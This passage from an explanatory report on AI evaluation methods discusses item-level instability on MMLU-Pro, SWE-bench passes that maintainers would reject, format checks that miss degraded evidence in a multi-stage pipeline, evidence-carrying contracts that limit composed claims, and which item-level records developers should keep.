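In this study, a hospital could not have used another model's item-level results to learn which questions are fragile. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this lack of agreement, because changes measured from separate halves of one model's answers had correlations of 0.60 to 0.87. But *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) found that instability was partly shared across models on a different benchmark, so whether another model's results help may depend on the test.

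The kind of added text matters too. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro with random webpages, random tokens or earlier questions and answers instead of invented words. The changes in its answers had an average correlation of only 0.37 between types of text. Item-level results from a test with invented words are therefore a weak guide to which answers a long patient record would change.

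Most of these figures also come from models with reasoning switched off, and the rest come from models on the lowest reasoning setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its item instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A hospital that lets its product reason should expect less instability than the table shows, but still some.

### What a pass mark leaves out

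A pass mark discards even more than an average, because it reduces each result to one of two values. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that roughly half of the ag -written PRs (proposed code changes) that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, could not revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on their ability. But an agent's pass rate still doesn't show how much usable code it produces.

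In systems with several stages, the pass mark is often a check on format. A program confirms that one stage's output contains the required fields, then hands it to the next stage. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested what such a check misses. The study used 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, each with four versions of the evidence: one clean, one compressed so that it lost detail, one with parts missing and one with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 processed every version in three stages, first making a decision, then auditing the evidence and the decision, and finally handling the case as an escalation. Of 720 planned calls, 713 produced usable records.

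| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Valid outputs that counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | All |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | None |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | None |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | None |

The share of valid outputs was 7 to 37 percentage points higher in degraded cases than in their own clean versions, while the share of successful outputs was 41 to 52 points lower. The rise in valid outputs was not reliable when parts of the evidence were missing, since all three uncertainty intervals for those cases included zero.

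The format check was therefore misleading in this pipeline. If clean and compressed evidence were equally common, only about 37% of the decisions that passed would rest on clean evidence. Rahman warns against concluding that bad evidence improves formatting in general. About half of the clean outputs failed the check, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The fall in success is harder to interpret. An output counted as successful only if its format was valid and the model had filled in its "validity judgment" field positively, so a stage that correctly reported inadequate evidence could count as a failure. The audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 valid audits of degraded evidence, so it appears to have been doing its job. But nobody independently checked the judgments, and the study did not measure whether the escalation stage deferred safely when it could not repair a case. The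 study is stronger evidence that format checks miss bad evidence than that the stages worked badly.

The format check did not use the judgment field in the model's outputs. Every valid clean output had a positive judgment and no valid degraded output did, so a pipeline that passed this field on could have stopped the degraded cases. This was a single run of one model, so the field may not be as reliable elsewhere. Perfect separation is also unusual, and the prompts may have given away which evidence was degraded. Rahman withheld the prompts and the raw answers, so an outsider can't rule this out.

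Format failures can also have different causes. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) compared nine model configurations and found that some with similar failure rates failed in different ways. A developer who knows only the failure rate can't tell whether to change the model, the instructions or the required format.

### Contracts that pass on the state of the evidence

One remedy is to give the next stage more than a pass or a fail. In *Evidence-Carrying Contracts for Safe Claim Composition in Data Marketplace Workflows*, Bui, Le and Huynh (2026) propose a scheme for businesses that trade data, where people can mistake a completed payment for proof that the buyer may use the data for a given purpose. The scheme's contracts limit what anyone may claim, unlike the contracts between agents in the previous section, which limit what an agent may do.

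Each stage has a list of requirements, and each requirement has one threshold for supporting evidence and another for refuting evidence. A requirement is supported if only the supporting evidence reaches its threshold, and refuted if only the refuting evidence does. It is in conflict if both do and unresolved if neither does. A body of supporting evidence is only as strong as the weakest item it needs, but a requirement can have several alternative bodies of evidence. If someone withdraws one item, the claim remains supported only if another body of evidence is sufficient without it.

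The final claim can be no stronger than the weakest stage allows:

$$c_{\text{final}} \preceq c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n$$

Here $c_i$ is the strongest claim that stage $i$ permits, $\wedge$ gives the strongest claim that all the stages permit, and $\preceq$ means "no stronger than". Each stage's guarantees must also satisfy the next stage's assumptions. In the hospital case, if the model and the doctors' review have support but nobody has tested the record search, the hospital can make only a conditional claim about its letters.

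Bui and colleagues checked the rule on an invented workflow with six stages. Each stage can be in one of four states, so there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ configurations.

| States of the six stages | Permitted result | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| All supported | Full claim | 1 |
| Some unresolved, none refuted or in conflict | Conditional claim | $2^6 - 1 = 63$ |
| Some refuted, none in conflict | Claim prohibited | $3^6 - 2^6 = 665$ |
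| At least one in conflict | No claim until someone resolves the conflict | $4^6 - 3^6 = 3{,}367$ |

Their program gave the prescribed result in every configuration. A deliberately faulty version of the rule, which treated unresolved stages as passes, produced 63 unsupported full claims. The researchers also planted eight errors in the program to check their tests. Running all 4,096 configurations exposed only four of the errors, and narrower tests of individual requirements and joins exposed the rest.

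These checks show that the program follows the rule, not that the rule works in practice. Bui and colleagues did not test the rule on real transactions, and they say it can't establish that evidence is authentic or that a contract lists every requirement. The counts also don't predict how often a real workflow would have to withhold a claim, because the configurations are not equally likely. If each of six stages independently had a 5% chance of conflicting evidence, the rule would withhold about 26% of claims for that reason.

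The rule also sets only an upper limit. If "supported" means 90% likely to be true and the six claims are independent, the probability that all six are true is only 53%, but the rule still permits the full claim. It cannot detect an effect modifier that nobody listed. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from a common source needs stronger treatment.

"Supported" is a kind of pass mark. If a stage is marked "supported" because its defect rate is below 3%, that result does not help a hospital that needs a rate below 1%, unless the contract also includes the estimated rate and its uncertainty.

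### What a report should keep

Reynolds asks developers to keep enough detail for someone to check a later claim that the developers or others intend to make. The table lists the main records he has in mind and a use for each.

| Record | What a later evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Each item's identifier, output and score | Reweight the results to match local cases |
| Repeated answers to the same item | Separate real changes from sampling noise |
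| Groups of items from one template or source | Avoid counting near-copies as independent |
| Prompts, tools and deliberate alterations | Compare the test's conditions with local ones |
| The grader's decisions | Look for grading errors or apply another standard |
| Model version and lineage | Find shared origins and outdated results |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already generates item-level data, which evaluators routinely discard after calculating the totals. It argues that releasing this data in a standard form should become the norm.

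Disclosing the data is therefore harder than collecting it. A hospital's test items may contain patient records, and a law firm's may be privileged. A developer may regard its prompts as trade secrets. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Releasing only scores and categories helps, but a category such as "patients on this ward taking this drug" may contain only one person. Broader categories protect that patient better but may merge cases that the next evaluator needs to separate.

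Reynolds suggests, as alternatives to full publication, controlled access, secure environments for running evaluations, independent auditors or sufficiently detailed derived data. An auditor could, for example, calculate a product's error rate on drug interactions and give the hospital only the result and its uncertainty. The hospital would then have to trust the auditor, and each new question would take another request.

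Keeping the records privately costs much less than publishing them and preserves these options. A developer who has deleted the records can answer a new question only by running the test again, which may be impossible if the model version is no longer available.
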